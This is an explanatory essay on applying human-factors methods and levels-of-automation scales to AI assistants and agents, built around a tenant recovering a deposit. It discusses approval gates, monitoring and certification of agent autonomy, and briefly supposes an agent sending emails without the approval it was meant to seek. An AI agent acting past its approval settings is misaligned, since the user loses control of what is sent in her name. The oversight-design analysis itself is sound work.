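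The main tool of the first phase is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. Each level provides the means for the level above, so people can move up from an item to see why it is there and down to see how to achieve it. If a pump fails in a power station, an operator can move up from the pump to its function, circulating coolant, and then to the need to remove heat. The operator can then look for other equipment that would serve the same need, even if nobody anticipated the failure.

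However, the method works only because the pump, the coolant and the heat belong to one plant that an analyst has already mapped. It allows for unexpected events, but only within a domain the analyst anticipated. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) draws on studies of process plants, electronic maintenance workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. These workplaces vary widely, and the libraries show that the method is not limited to industrial equipment, but an analyst could still say what each one contained.

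An analyst can describe a librarian's work without describing tenancy law, even though visitors can ask about any subject. The librarian's job ends when she finds a tenant a book on tenancy law, and the tenant has to apply it to her own dispute over a stained carpet. An assistant tells the tenant whether her case is strong, so it can be wrong about tenancy law as well as about where to look.

### Two hierarchies

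The table below applies the abstraction hierarchy to the assistant and to recovering a deposit. Writers use different names for the levels. The deposit column is general because the law differs from place to place.

| Level | The assistant | Recovering a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help users with what they ask | Return to the tenant whatever the landlord has no right to keep |
| Values and priorities | Accuracy, usefulness, speed, safety | Payment only for real damage; adequate proof; deadlines met; effort in proportion to the sum |
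| Functions | Answer questions, write text, take actions | Establish the flat's condition before and after; price the damage; notify the other party; negotiate; obtain a ruling |
| Processes | Predict tokens, search the web, run tools | Photograph rooms, compare dates, get repair quotes, send a dated letter, file a claim |
| Physical form | Servers, a phone, a text box | The carpet, the walls, the photographs, the tenancy agreement, the landlord's letters, the money |

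The assistant column is accurate, but it would be just as accurate for someone who wanted a recipe or help with a skin rash. Only the lower rows are specific, and they describe the machine. A developer might use them to trace a fault in web search, but they don't show what would make one answer to the tenant better than another.

A designer can turn the laws, deadlines, evidence and parties in the deposit column into requirements. For example, the assistant should find out where the flat is before discussing permitted deductions. It should also ask when the tenancy ended, because deadlines may depend on that date. An evaluator can write test questions for each function.

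This hierarchy also helps with events that no one listed. The tenant has no signed inventory, the obvious proof of the carpet's condition. Moving up from the inventory leads to its function, which is to establish the flat's condition at the start of the tenancy. Moving back down leads to other evidence that serves this function, such as the photographs, and perhaps old emails about the carpet or the listing that first advertised the flat. If the landlord claims that the photographs show a different flat, the same reasoning leads to their dates and to details such as the view from the window. The hierarchy still applies after the tenant decides to settle for half, because her decision changes her priorities but not the law or the evidence.

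The match with classical systems is not exact, because the constraints here are mostly social. A landlord can ignore a deadline, whereas coolant always follows physical laws. The boundary also depends partly on the analyst, who has to decide what to include if the tenant owes a month's rent or needs a reference from this landlord for her next flat. Someone who knows about renting can make these decisions in an afternoon, but no amount of expertise would settle the boundary of "help users with what they ask".

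An analyst can therefore study the user's domain instead of the tool. This is easier when the domain is familiar, and *Work Domain Analysis*, by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, teaches the method using an ordinary home as its example. Hierarchical task analysis can then cover the details. Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues compared the two methods in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, found that they produced very different but highly complementary results, and recommended using both. For the deposit, the domain analysis would show that notifying the landlord is an essential function, and the task analysis would show how a letter can go wrong.

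### Published attempts

Few studies published between 2024 and 2026 appear to apply either method to language-model systems. The clearest example, *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025), applies cognitive work analysis to Brazilian children's use of conversational agents. It limits the domain to children aged 9 to 11, mostly at home, and divides their use into school, discovery and entertainment. "Discovery" could include anything, but a designer still learns a lot from knowing the child's age and who else is in the room.

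Figueiredo's fieldwork involved 23 people, including nine children and their parents, over seven weeks in 2021. The children mainly used Google Assistant and Siri, so the domain analysis was based on an older kind of assistant. She then turned the ways parents help with homework into structured prompts and tested them with the language model GPT-4o-mini on 1,200 simulated exchanges. Compared with an unstructured baseline, the structured prompts improved readability, coherence, and the number, depth and variety of the questions the model asked. Some of this gain was to be expected, since the prompts were written to encourage that kind of questioning. No real children took part in the second study, so the results don't show that anyone learned more.

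*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) reaches a similar idea from software design. It proposes that developers identify a domain's technical, legal and institutional constraints and put them into a form that an AI system can use. The proposal is for domain-specific systems, which it explicitly distinguishes from general-purpose conversational products, so it avoids the boundary problem by leaving those products out. This would be a sensible limit for a housing charity that builds a deposit adviser on top of a language model.

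*Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) reports that task analysis of any kind is fairly rare for social robots, which, like AI assistants, hold open-ended conversations, and that hierarchical task analysis has been used mostly for industrial and service robots. It also raises the old complaint that the method doesn't settle why a task should have two sub-goals and not three.

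### How many domains there are

The drawback of moving to the user's domain is that each domain needs its own analysis. A survey of American workers gives some idea of how many analyses that might take. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from ONET, a US government database. Workers marked the tasks they did, and then the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

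More than a fifth of workers used generative AI in over 80% of occupations and for about 40% of detailed tasks, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. To compare sources, Bick and colleagues grouped the tasks into 332 types. If each type needed its own domain analysis, and each analysis took two weeks, one team would need nearly 13 years to finish. Task types are not the same as domains, and two weeks is a guess, but a complete set of analyses is clearly impractical.

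An evaluator might manage without one if a few task types accounted for most use, since testing those would cover most of what people do. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with classifications of conversations from three AI companies, and the answer depends heavily on the source:

| Source | Largest task type | Its share of use | Share of the ten largest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of workers | Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 22.2% |
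| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Editing written material | 15.1% | 53.0% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 46.0% |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Gathering information | 23.2% | 60.8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the companies' researchers classified conversations. They usually didn't know the user's occupation, so they tended to choose generic labels. Over 15% of the ChatGPT conversations counted as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

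The sources also count different things. According to Bick and colleagues, a task's share of conversations depends on the product of three quantities: how common the task is, what share of the people who do it use AI for it, and how many conversations each use takes. If two tasks are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes nine messages and the other takes one, a count of messages would give them shares of 90% and 10%, while the survey would give each 50%. The survey therefore shows the variety of tasks better than the amount of use, though it may miss some of that variety because it covers only ten tasks per worker.

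Broader categories don't fully remove the disagreement. When Bick and colleagues reduced the 332 types to nine, the correlation between the survey and the ChatGPT data rose from 0.11 to 0.58, but the correlation for Microsoft rose only from 0.10 to 0.20.

So a few task types cover roughly half of use if "editing" counts as one task, and about a fifth if the purpose of the editing matters. For judging an assistant, the purpose usually does matter. A classifier could reasonably file the tenant's letter under editing or writing, along with wedding speeches and job applications. An evaluator who sampled from that category would learn whether the assistant writes clear letters, but might never check a legal deadline. Sampling common tasks is a workable substitute for a complete analysis only when the evaluator records the domain as well as the activity. (The mix of tasks in the sample will also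 affect any overall figure for reliability.)

The survey's task list includes no tasks from private life, although 55% of American adults under 65 use generative AI outside work, compared with 45% of workers who use it for their jobs. The entry closest to the tenant's first request is researching laws and precedents. About half of the workers who do this research use AI for it. Many of them could presumably tell if it cited a repealed statute, but the tenant probably couldn't.

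Any sample will also go out of date. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's use of AI for other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. This assumes that workers inclined to use AI don't gravitate towards particular tasks within their broad occupation, which may not be quite true. But if people who start by using AI for editing tend to go on to use it for other tasks, an evaluator who samples only once will miss some later uses.

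Sampling by frequency also tends to miss rare requests. If one conversation in 5,000 concerns a deposit, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of containing none. Yet if 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation each, 240,000 conversations a week would concern a deposit. Annett's stopping rule can help here, though he didn't intend it for this use. An evaluator can estimate *p* × *c* for whole domains, multiply by the number of people affected, and do a full domain analysis only where the result is large. A housing charity can choose more easily, because its case files already show which problems its clients bring.

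## Assigning a classical level of automation

After choosing and describing a task, a designer decides how much of it to give to the machine. Engineers often express this as a level of automation, a position on a scale that runs from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. The best-known scale has ten levels, and people now use it for chatbots as well as autopilots.

### The ten levels

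Sheridan and Verplank drew up their scale for undersea vehicles. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In plain words, the levels are:

1. The person does the whole job.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and recommends one.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
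5. The computer picks an action and does it if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. It does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know.
10. It also determines whether to do the job at all.

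The condensed version that most people cite dates from 2000 and differs slightly. Its level 3 is a shortlist, and the single recommendation moves up to level 4. Mutlu, in *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides from 2026, uses the condensed version and puts Google Maps at 4 because it suggests a best route and lets the user pick another. On the 1978 list, that would be a 3. Anyone who reports a level should therefore name the version. (The numbers below follow the 1978 list.)

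Mutlu considers two steps especially important. Between levels 5 and 6, the machine starts to act unless someone stops it. Between levels 7 and 8, it stops reporting everything it does. These thresholds are easier to apply than the full scale, but some cases are still debatable. Mutlu places autocorrect at level 6 because the user has a moment to undo the change. But if the text has already changed, the user is reversing an action rather than preventing it, which fits level 7 better.

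### Scoring each stage separately

In their 2000 model, Parasuraman and colleagues applied a scale to each of the four stages of automation. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent.

In the airliner collision avoidance system, for example, the first two stages are highly automated. The system then issues one instruction, such as "climb", and the pilot carries it out, so decision selection is at level 4 and action implementation is at level 1. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and the displays show what it is doing, decision selection and action implementation both rise to about level 7.

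To choose between the two versions, a designer considers how each would affect the pilot's workload, situational awareness, complacency and manual skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be and how easily the parts fit together, and revises the levels if necessary. With another aircraft 30 seconds away, a list of options (level 2) would waste time, and so might a request for approval (level 5). Automatic flight avoids the delay while the pilot reacts, but a false alarm then moves the aircraft instead of just startling the crew. The scores show where the two designs differ, but the designer still has to decide between them.

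The levels also don't show whether a person has a duty to follow the advice. Airlines train pilots to follow these instructions promptly unless doing so would be unsafe, although level 4 suggests that pilots are free to refuse. Advice that an assistant gives a tenant is also at level 4, but the tenant has no such duty.

The ten levels are worded in terms of options and actions, so they fit the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, badly. Level 6, for example, gives a person time to stop the computer before it acts, but it isn't clear what they would be stopping when the computer is gathering information. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) solves this by defining a separate set of six levels, from 0 to 5, for each stage. For the first two stages, the upper levels depend on who controls the criteria. At level 2, the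 system follows the user's settings. At level 3, the system or its designers set the criteria, but the user can change them. At level 4, the user can see the criteria but not change them, and at level 5 the user can do neither.

Ruscio and colleagues, who work on human factors at Airbus, apply this framework to a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. They give it 3 for gathering information, 5 for analysis, 2 for decisions and 0 for action, since the controller approves the tool's advice and gives the crew their instructions. For busier traffic, a designer might keep the first two scores but raise decisions to 3 and action to 4. The controller would then have time to veto a decision, and would monitor while the system sends the aircraft its arrival time. The scores make the two designs easy to compare, although the framework had not yet been validated when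 they published it.

### Scoring the deposit conversation

The table scores the tenant's four requests in the same way, for an assistant that can search the web and access her email. It rates the first two stages "low" or "high" and uses the 1978 levels for the others.

| Request | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may a landlord deduct? | High: it finds the law | High | 1 | 1 |
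| Is my case strong? | Low: she supplies the evidence | High | 1, or 3 if it lists options and recommends one | 1 |
| Draft a letter | Low: it uses what she has said | High | 4 | 1 or 7 |
| Send it and pursue the reply | High: it reads the landlord's emails | High | 4 if she approves each message, otherwise 7 | 5 if she approves each message, otherwise 7 |

The third row has two scores for action because the score depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to recover the deposit, the letter is only a proposal until she sends it, so the score is 1. If the task is to write a letter, the assistant has done all of it and shown her the result, so the score is 7. Pak and colleagues took something like the second view when they counted "action specification" as the fourth stage.

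A draft also combines stages that are separate in a cockpit. Suppose the letter reads, "The mark on the carpet is normal wear, so please return the full £900 within 14 days, or I will file a claim." This contains an analysis (the mark is normal wear), several decisions (the sum, the deadline and the threat) and the finished wording. The pilot hears "climb" before the aircraft moves, but the tenant receives everything at once. She may correct the tone and approve the letter without noticing that she has also committed herself to filing a claim if the money isn't returned.

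A designer can separate the stages again by having the assistant first propose the sum, the grounds and the deadline, and write the letter only after the user agrees. This takes an extra turn, which would be tedious for a birthday message but is probably worthwhile for a legal threat.

### How wording changes the level

The table describes one version of the conversation, and small changes in what the tenant types would change the scores. "What could I do about the carpet?" invites a list of options, which is level 2. "What should I do?" invites a recommendation, which is level 3 or 4. If the assistant has access to her email, "Sort this out with him" may raise the level to 7. If she adds "and only bother me if he refuses", the level rises to about 9, because the assistant has to decide whether an offer of half the money counts as a refusal.

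The level changes in the same way at the earlier stages. When the assistant chooses web pages by criteria that the tenant can't see, it is near the top of the Airbus scale for gathering information. The instruction "Use only the government's website" brings it down to about 2, because the tenant has set the criteria. She changes the level with an ordinary sentence and may not know that she has done so, whereas a pilot uses a knob or button designed for the purpose.

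The level can also vary between replies to the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator sends "What should I do about the carpet?" 20 times and gets a single recommendation (level 4) in 13 replies, a list of options (level 2) in five, and a question that leaves the user to solve the problem (level 1) in two. The evaluator should report these counts rather than the average level of 3.2. None of the replies is at that level, and the average isn't meaningful because the levels are ranks and nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

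For actions, the rare cases matter most. If an agent asks for approval before 98% of its messages only because the model tends to do so, the chance that it sends at least one of 30 messages without asking is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, assuming the lapses are independent. If the software blocks every message until the tenant presses a button, that chance should be close to zero. Vendors of both products could truthfully advertise that they "ask before sending", but only the second product is reliably at level 5.

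### Mode errors in the cockpit

Classical machines usually change level when they change mode, and operators sometimes lose track of the mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the machine is in another. The error requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

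Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that these errors were becoming harder to avoid as designers added modes. Early word processors changed mode only when the user did something, whereas newer aircraft could change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a programmed altitude. One of their cases is an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, probably without realising how close it was. That close to the target, selecting a lower altitude also activated OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines went to idle and the aircraft kept up its speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

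Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% were unaware that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he had been following the standard procedure rather than acting on an understanding of the system. Several pilots entered a new target without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods contrasted this with communicating with a human colleague, who would have understood what the new target was for.

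### When there is no mode to display

A language model would probably have handled that last mistake well, since it can usually infer what a person wants from an incomplete instruction. But it may also infer an intention the person doesn't have.

Suppose the tenant prepares for an argument by asking the assistant to respond as her landlord's lawyer would. Later in the same conversation, she asks whether her case is strong. The assistant, still playing the lawyer, tells her that it is weak. This resembles a mode error, because she has forgotten the role she assigned and the same question would have received a different answer in a new conversation. But no designer created a "landlord's lawyer" mode, so no indicator shows it and no manual describes it. It may also have no definite end, as its influence on the answers could fade over several turns.

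She is wrong about the assumptions behind the answer. These include whose side the assistant is arguing, which country's law it is using, which documents it has read and whether it is free to act. A designer can't list every assumption, but can show the few that matter in a given domain. For a question about a tenant's deposit, a line above each answer might read "Law: Scotland. Evidence: photographs, no inventory. Arguing for: tenant. Emails: drafts only."

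The last item can come from the software's settings, so it should be accurate. The model would have to write the others, and it may misstate its assumptions, just as it may get the law wrong. But the tenant can easily check the country, and catching an error there is useful even if the rest of the line is imperfect.

Sarter and Woods discussed several remedies for cockpits that also make sense for AI assistants. One was to have fewer modes, and another was a history display that shows past instructions and what the system did in response. A chat already keeps a transcript, but an agent's user also needs a record of its actions, such as the emails it has sent. They also considered having the machine question any input that looked wrong, but warned that it would interrupt far too often unless it could infer the user's intention. An assistant is better at inferring intentions than a 1990s flight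 computer, but a user who has to confirm five assumptions before every answer will soon confirm them without reading.

An evaluator can also borrow a testing method from Sarter and Woods. They preferred to build events into a scenario that would reveal a pilot's wrong beliefs through behaviour, because stopping the simulation to ask questions changes what people attend to. With an assistant, the evaluator could give an agent permission to send email in a test account, wait until the participant has spent some time editing drafts, and then see whether the participant types "tell him I'll sue" without expecting the agent to send a message.

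### Permission settings as modes

Some current products have fixed modes, such as ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. In 2025, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, could choose a plan mode, in which the agent read files and proposed changes without making them; a default mode, in which it asked before each edit; or a mode in which it made edits without asking. For edits, these correspond fairly well to levels 4, 5 and 7. A permission to send email is also a mode, since it fixes what the assistant can do until someone changes it.

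Classical advice applies to these settings almost unchanged. The product should display the current mode, make changes obvious and avoid having too many modes. A programmer who types "fix this" thinking the agent is in plan mode can make an ordinary mode error and end up with changed files. The number of modes can grow quickly. If an assistant has five connected tools and each can be off, set to ask first or set to act freely, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the user can't tell which one is active from a single word such as "agent".

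However, these settings limit only the actions an assistant can take, not how much of the analysis and decision it takes over. With email switched off, the tenant can still get a list of options, a firm recommendation or a finished letter with a deadline she didn't choose. Permission settings therefore replace much of what modes did for the action stage but little of what they did for the earlier stages.

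OpenAI's plan to merge Chat and Work could make this harder for users to follow. If the merged product automatically switches from answering to working depending on the request, users will face mode changes they didn't directly command, as pilots did. The product could still keep a separate permission for each kind of action, which would matter more to the tenant than the name of the mode.

### The dispute over levels in their original domains

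Some of the people who know the scales best think fixed modes are not enough to make them useful. In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to a paper by the engineer David Kaber and replies to it. According to EE World's summary, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. He wanted to improve the scales rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he repeated that designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level, as a basis for more detailed frameworks.

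Sheridan replied that making a science of function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. He adds in his book that the 1978 scale was never meant as a guide to design. This fits poorly with the 2000 model, which he co-wrote and presented as an objective basis for such decisions. He had earlier organised and chaired a debate on whether such decisions can be rational, summarised the following year in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998).

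In the sharpest reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the scales predict little about complex work and depend on data that "we largely do not have". They quoted a researcher who wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would.

Their main evidence comes from four experiments with non-student participants in the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect, plus one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0, 1 and 0, averaging about 0.04, compared with 0.51 in the full meta-analysis. In the nuclear experiment, operators had better situation awareness with more automation, the reverse of the usual pattern.

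Five experiments can't show that the levels have no effect. Studies with professionals are often small, and non-significant differences count as ties, so some of those zeros may hide real effects. Still, given these results, a control-room designer has little reason to trust a prediction based on a level alone. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis gives some support to such predictions for simple work. That support is of limited use for assistants, because the laboratory tasks were bounded and the experimenter fixed the level, while a chatbot's user can change both the task and the level with one sentence.

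Practitioners have reportedly tried the levels of automation and given up on them. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of the levels for their pilots but later dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

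Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels as useful and argues that designers should not discard them before they have something better. He also points to the levels for self-driving cars from SAE International, an engineering body, which are now widely used. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

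They are right about prediction, but Kaber's defence is stronger if the levels are only meant to describe automation. The SAE levels give engineers and regulators a shared way to say who is driving, even if the levels can't be used to predict how a driver will react. Ruscio and colleagues make a similar point for Airbus, listing the weaknesses of existing scales, including that experts can struggle to assign a level, but still arguing that engineers need to map what the person and the machine each do before designing an interface. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, goes further, arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

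### What a level can describe

A level is still useful for describing a single feature or a single turn of a conversation. Evaluators should report it with the version of the scale, the task, the user's exact request and the permissions in force. If the level varies between runs, they should also report how many runs fell at each level. For example, an evaluator might write that when email is set to "ask first" and the tenant asks the assistant to send her letter, the assistant is at level 5 for carrying out the action, and the software enforces this. Another evaluator could then repeat the test and dispute the rating.

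A single level can't describe the whole assistant, because the deposit conversation alone runs from level 1 to level 7. The highest level the assistant can reach is useful to someone assessing security, but it is almost no help in describing the first three requests. The SAE standard avoids a similar problem by assigning a level to the driving feature in use, so one car can be at different levels on the same trip. A newer scale written for agents would have the same problem if someone used it to label an entire product.

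A housing charity choosing an assistant should therefore be wary of a seller who advertises a "level 5 assistant". It could ask the seller to guarantee that the software will send nothing to a landlord until the client has seen the full text and approved it. That is level 5 for one action, and the charity can check it in an afternoon. The charity would have to watch some clients use the assistant to find out whether they read the text before approving it.

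## Choosing among the newer autonomy scales

A regulator writing rules for thousands of agents needs a short way to describe their autonomy, and so does a developer explaining a product to its users. A charity that wants a guarantee about one action can demand it without using a scale. Researchers have proposed several new scales since 2020, and some use the same names for different things. To choose among them, it helps to ask what each one measures, who assigns the level and what decision the level is meant to inform.

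### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job.

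They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. This distinction is useful for the tenant's fourth request, that the assistant send her letter and pursue the reply. Connecting the assistant to her email increases its agency, while letting it send without asking increases its autonomy.

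Each level requires the product to have certain controls. The right-hand column applies them to a single hypothetical agent whose settings the tenant can change.

| Level and user's role | Controls the product must have | What the tenant does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user manages the plan, and invokes or approves each action | Decides every step and asks for one email at a time |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent can hand work to each other and see the same record of progress | Edits the plan, rewrites drafts and phones the landlord herself |
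| L3, consultant | The agent can collect detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Says what she would settle for and comments on drafts |
| L4, approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Answers yes or no before the agent makes an offer or a threat |
| L5, observer | An emergency off switch | Reads the log and can stop the agent |

The model, the tools and the email account are the same in every row, so capability and agency don't change. If the tenant starts at L3, gets tired of questions about what she would settle for, and selects "only ask before sending", the agent moves to L4. If she then turns off approvals and the agent also stops asking for help when it gets stuck, it moves to L5.

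Some important changes to an agent's settings don't change its level. Suppose the agent writes 30 messages during the dispute. The user sees all 30 if it asks before sending each one, but she may see only four if it asks just before sending those that mention money. Both settings are L4 because she is an approver in each, but under the second the landlord gets 26 messages that she hasn't read. On the ten-level scale, the same change moves those 26 messages from level 5 to level 7.

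Approval can also be part of L1, where the user does the planning, so a vendor who says that users approve every action has not shown the product's level.

### Certificates, and how to award them

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for agents, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. A third party, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, although minor updates might get a faster review.

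A maximum level suits a product with adjustable settings better than a single level does. If a charity insisted on an L4 certificate, it would know that no client could switch the agent to L5 by accident. But it couldn't learn from the certificate whether a client sees 30 messages or four. Because the agent's output varies between runs, testers would also have to decide, for instance, how many unapproved emails in 1,000 runs should disqualify it. A developer who updates the model every month would spend a lot of time renewing the certificate.

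Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a threshold for success and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is L5. Otherwise, a user starts to help, at first only with approvals and rejections (L4), then with advice (L3), and so on until the agent succeeds. The least user involvement the agent needs to succeed determines its level.

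Unfortunately, this procedure makes the autonomy level depend on capability again. Suppose an agent sends emails without asking and gets the deadline wrong in 40% of cases. It would fail a 90% threshold on its own and might pass only when a user rewrites its drafts, which would make it L2. But the product doesn't make the agent wait for those rewrites. In real use it would be an unsupervised agent that often makes mistakes, and an L2 certificate would be dangerously reassuring.

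Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure, and elsewhere they say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*. An evaluator could follow that definition by logging the requests and reporting the success rate separately.

### Capability

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define six levels of autonomy, from 0 (no AI) to 5 ("AI as an Agent"), and estimate how capable a system would have to be for people to deploy it successfully at each level. Level 4, for example, in which the AI drives the interaction and the human gives guidance, probably needs a general system at their "Expert" level of performance. They assign the autonomy levels to broad kinds of use to discuss risks that may arise on the way to artificial general intelligence, and they don't offer a procedure for rating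 a product.

Feng and colleagues write that earlier frameworks suggested powerful capabilities matter only at the higher levels of autonomy. This is a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who state that capability makes higher levels possible but does not determine the level, and that a low level may suit some tasks even when a very capable system is available.

The level names cause more confusion. Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues name the user's. At Morris's level 2, the AI is the consultant, so the human leads and calls on it for help, but at Feng's L3 the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A contract for a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean almost opposite things to the two parties.

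Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, offers a scale from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent has to monitor its own limits and hand over control when it should. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies the scale to experimental agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. It puts them at L2 because they did these sub-tasks by themselves but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

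### Oversight

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels for self-driving cars so that regulators can match oversight to autonomy. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. They suggest that an A.1 agent may need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

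"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), the complexity of their goals, and generality. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because both are rated A.3. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude gets E.3.

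The adaptation from cars isn't always convincing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 as A.2, a level at which the user must be ready to take control at any time. That requirement makes sense for a driver on a motorway, but a chatbot waiting for the next message isn't doing anything a user could take over.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, treat the autonomy level as a result of the task, the context and how people and AI work together, so the same agent can have different levels in different situations. This fits the deposit conversation well. Their five levels, AL0 to AL4, depend on whether the AI may execute a task, break it into sub-tasks, start new tasks and reorganise the collaboration. So far they have only illustrated the idea with a tool for analysing software requirements.

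### Control as a second dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, plots automation and human control on separate axes, so that both can be high. He rejects the idea, implied by the ten-level scale, that more automation must mean less human control. A phone camera, for example, adjusts the focus and exposure automatically, but the user frames the picture and can touch the screen to change the focus.

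He also compares four designs for pain relief in hospital. A drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine is low on both automation and human control. A machine that chooses the dose using body sensors is high on automation and low on control. A trigger that the patient squeezes is the reverse, and needs a lockout period of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. The design that is high on both keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, while a hospital control centre monitors the devices.

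Some of the trade-off remains in this last design. The patient decides when to ask for relief and the machine sets the amount, so neither fully controls the dose. A designer could describe that division with the four stages of automation. But the second axis also covers whether people can see what the machine is doing, stop it and reverse its actions, which a level of automation mostly leaves out. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need to develop objective measures for both axes, so for now designers place systems on his chart using their own judgment.

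### The fourth request on each scale

The table classifies an agent that plans the correspondence with the landlord, first with an approval step before every message and then without one. The classifications are judgments, and another rater could dispute several.

| Scale | The tenant approves each message | The agent sends without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4; L3 if it also asks for her preferences; L2 if she can rewrite drafts and take over | L4 if it asks when stuck, otherwise L5 |
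| Morris and colleagues | 4 | 5 |
| Mirsky | L2 | L2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy only) | A.3 | A.4 |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL3 | Between AL3 and AL4 |
| Shneiderman | High automation; high control if she can also edit and set limits | High automation, low control |

Mirsky's level stays the same because the approval step is part of the software and doesn't make the agent any better at recognising its limits. An agent that stopped and handed over when the landlord's lawyer raised an unfamiliar point would be at L3, even if it sent routine messages freely, so an agent can gain a level on this scale by doing less on its own.

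Hasan and colleagues' levels depend on who has authority over the plan. An agent that breaks the dispute into steps and starts new messages is at AL3, even if it waits for approval before sending them. Their rough conversion matches AL3 to levels 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale, but an agent that waits for approval is at level 5. If the agent doesn't need approval, it has too much freedom for AL3, which requires human approval of critical decisions, but it isn't at AL4 because it can't reorganise the collaboration.

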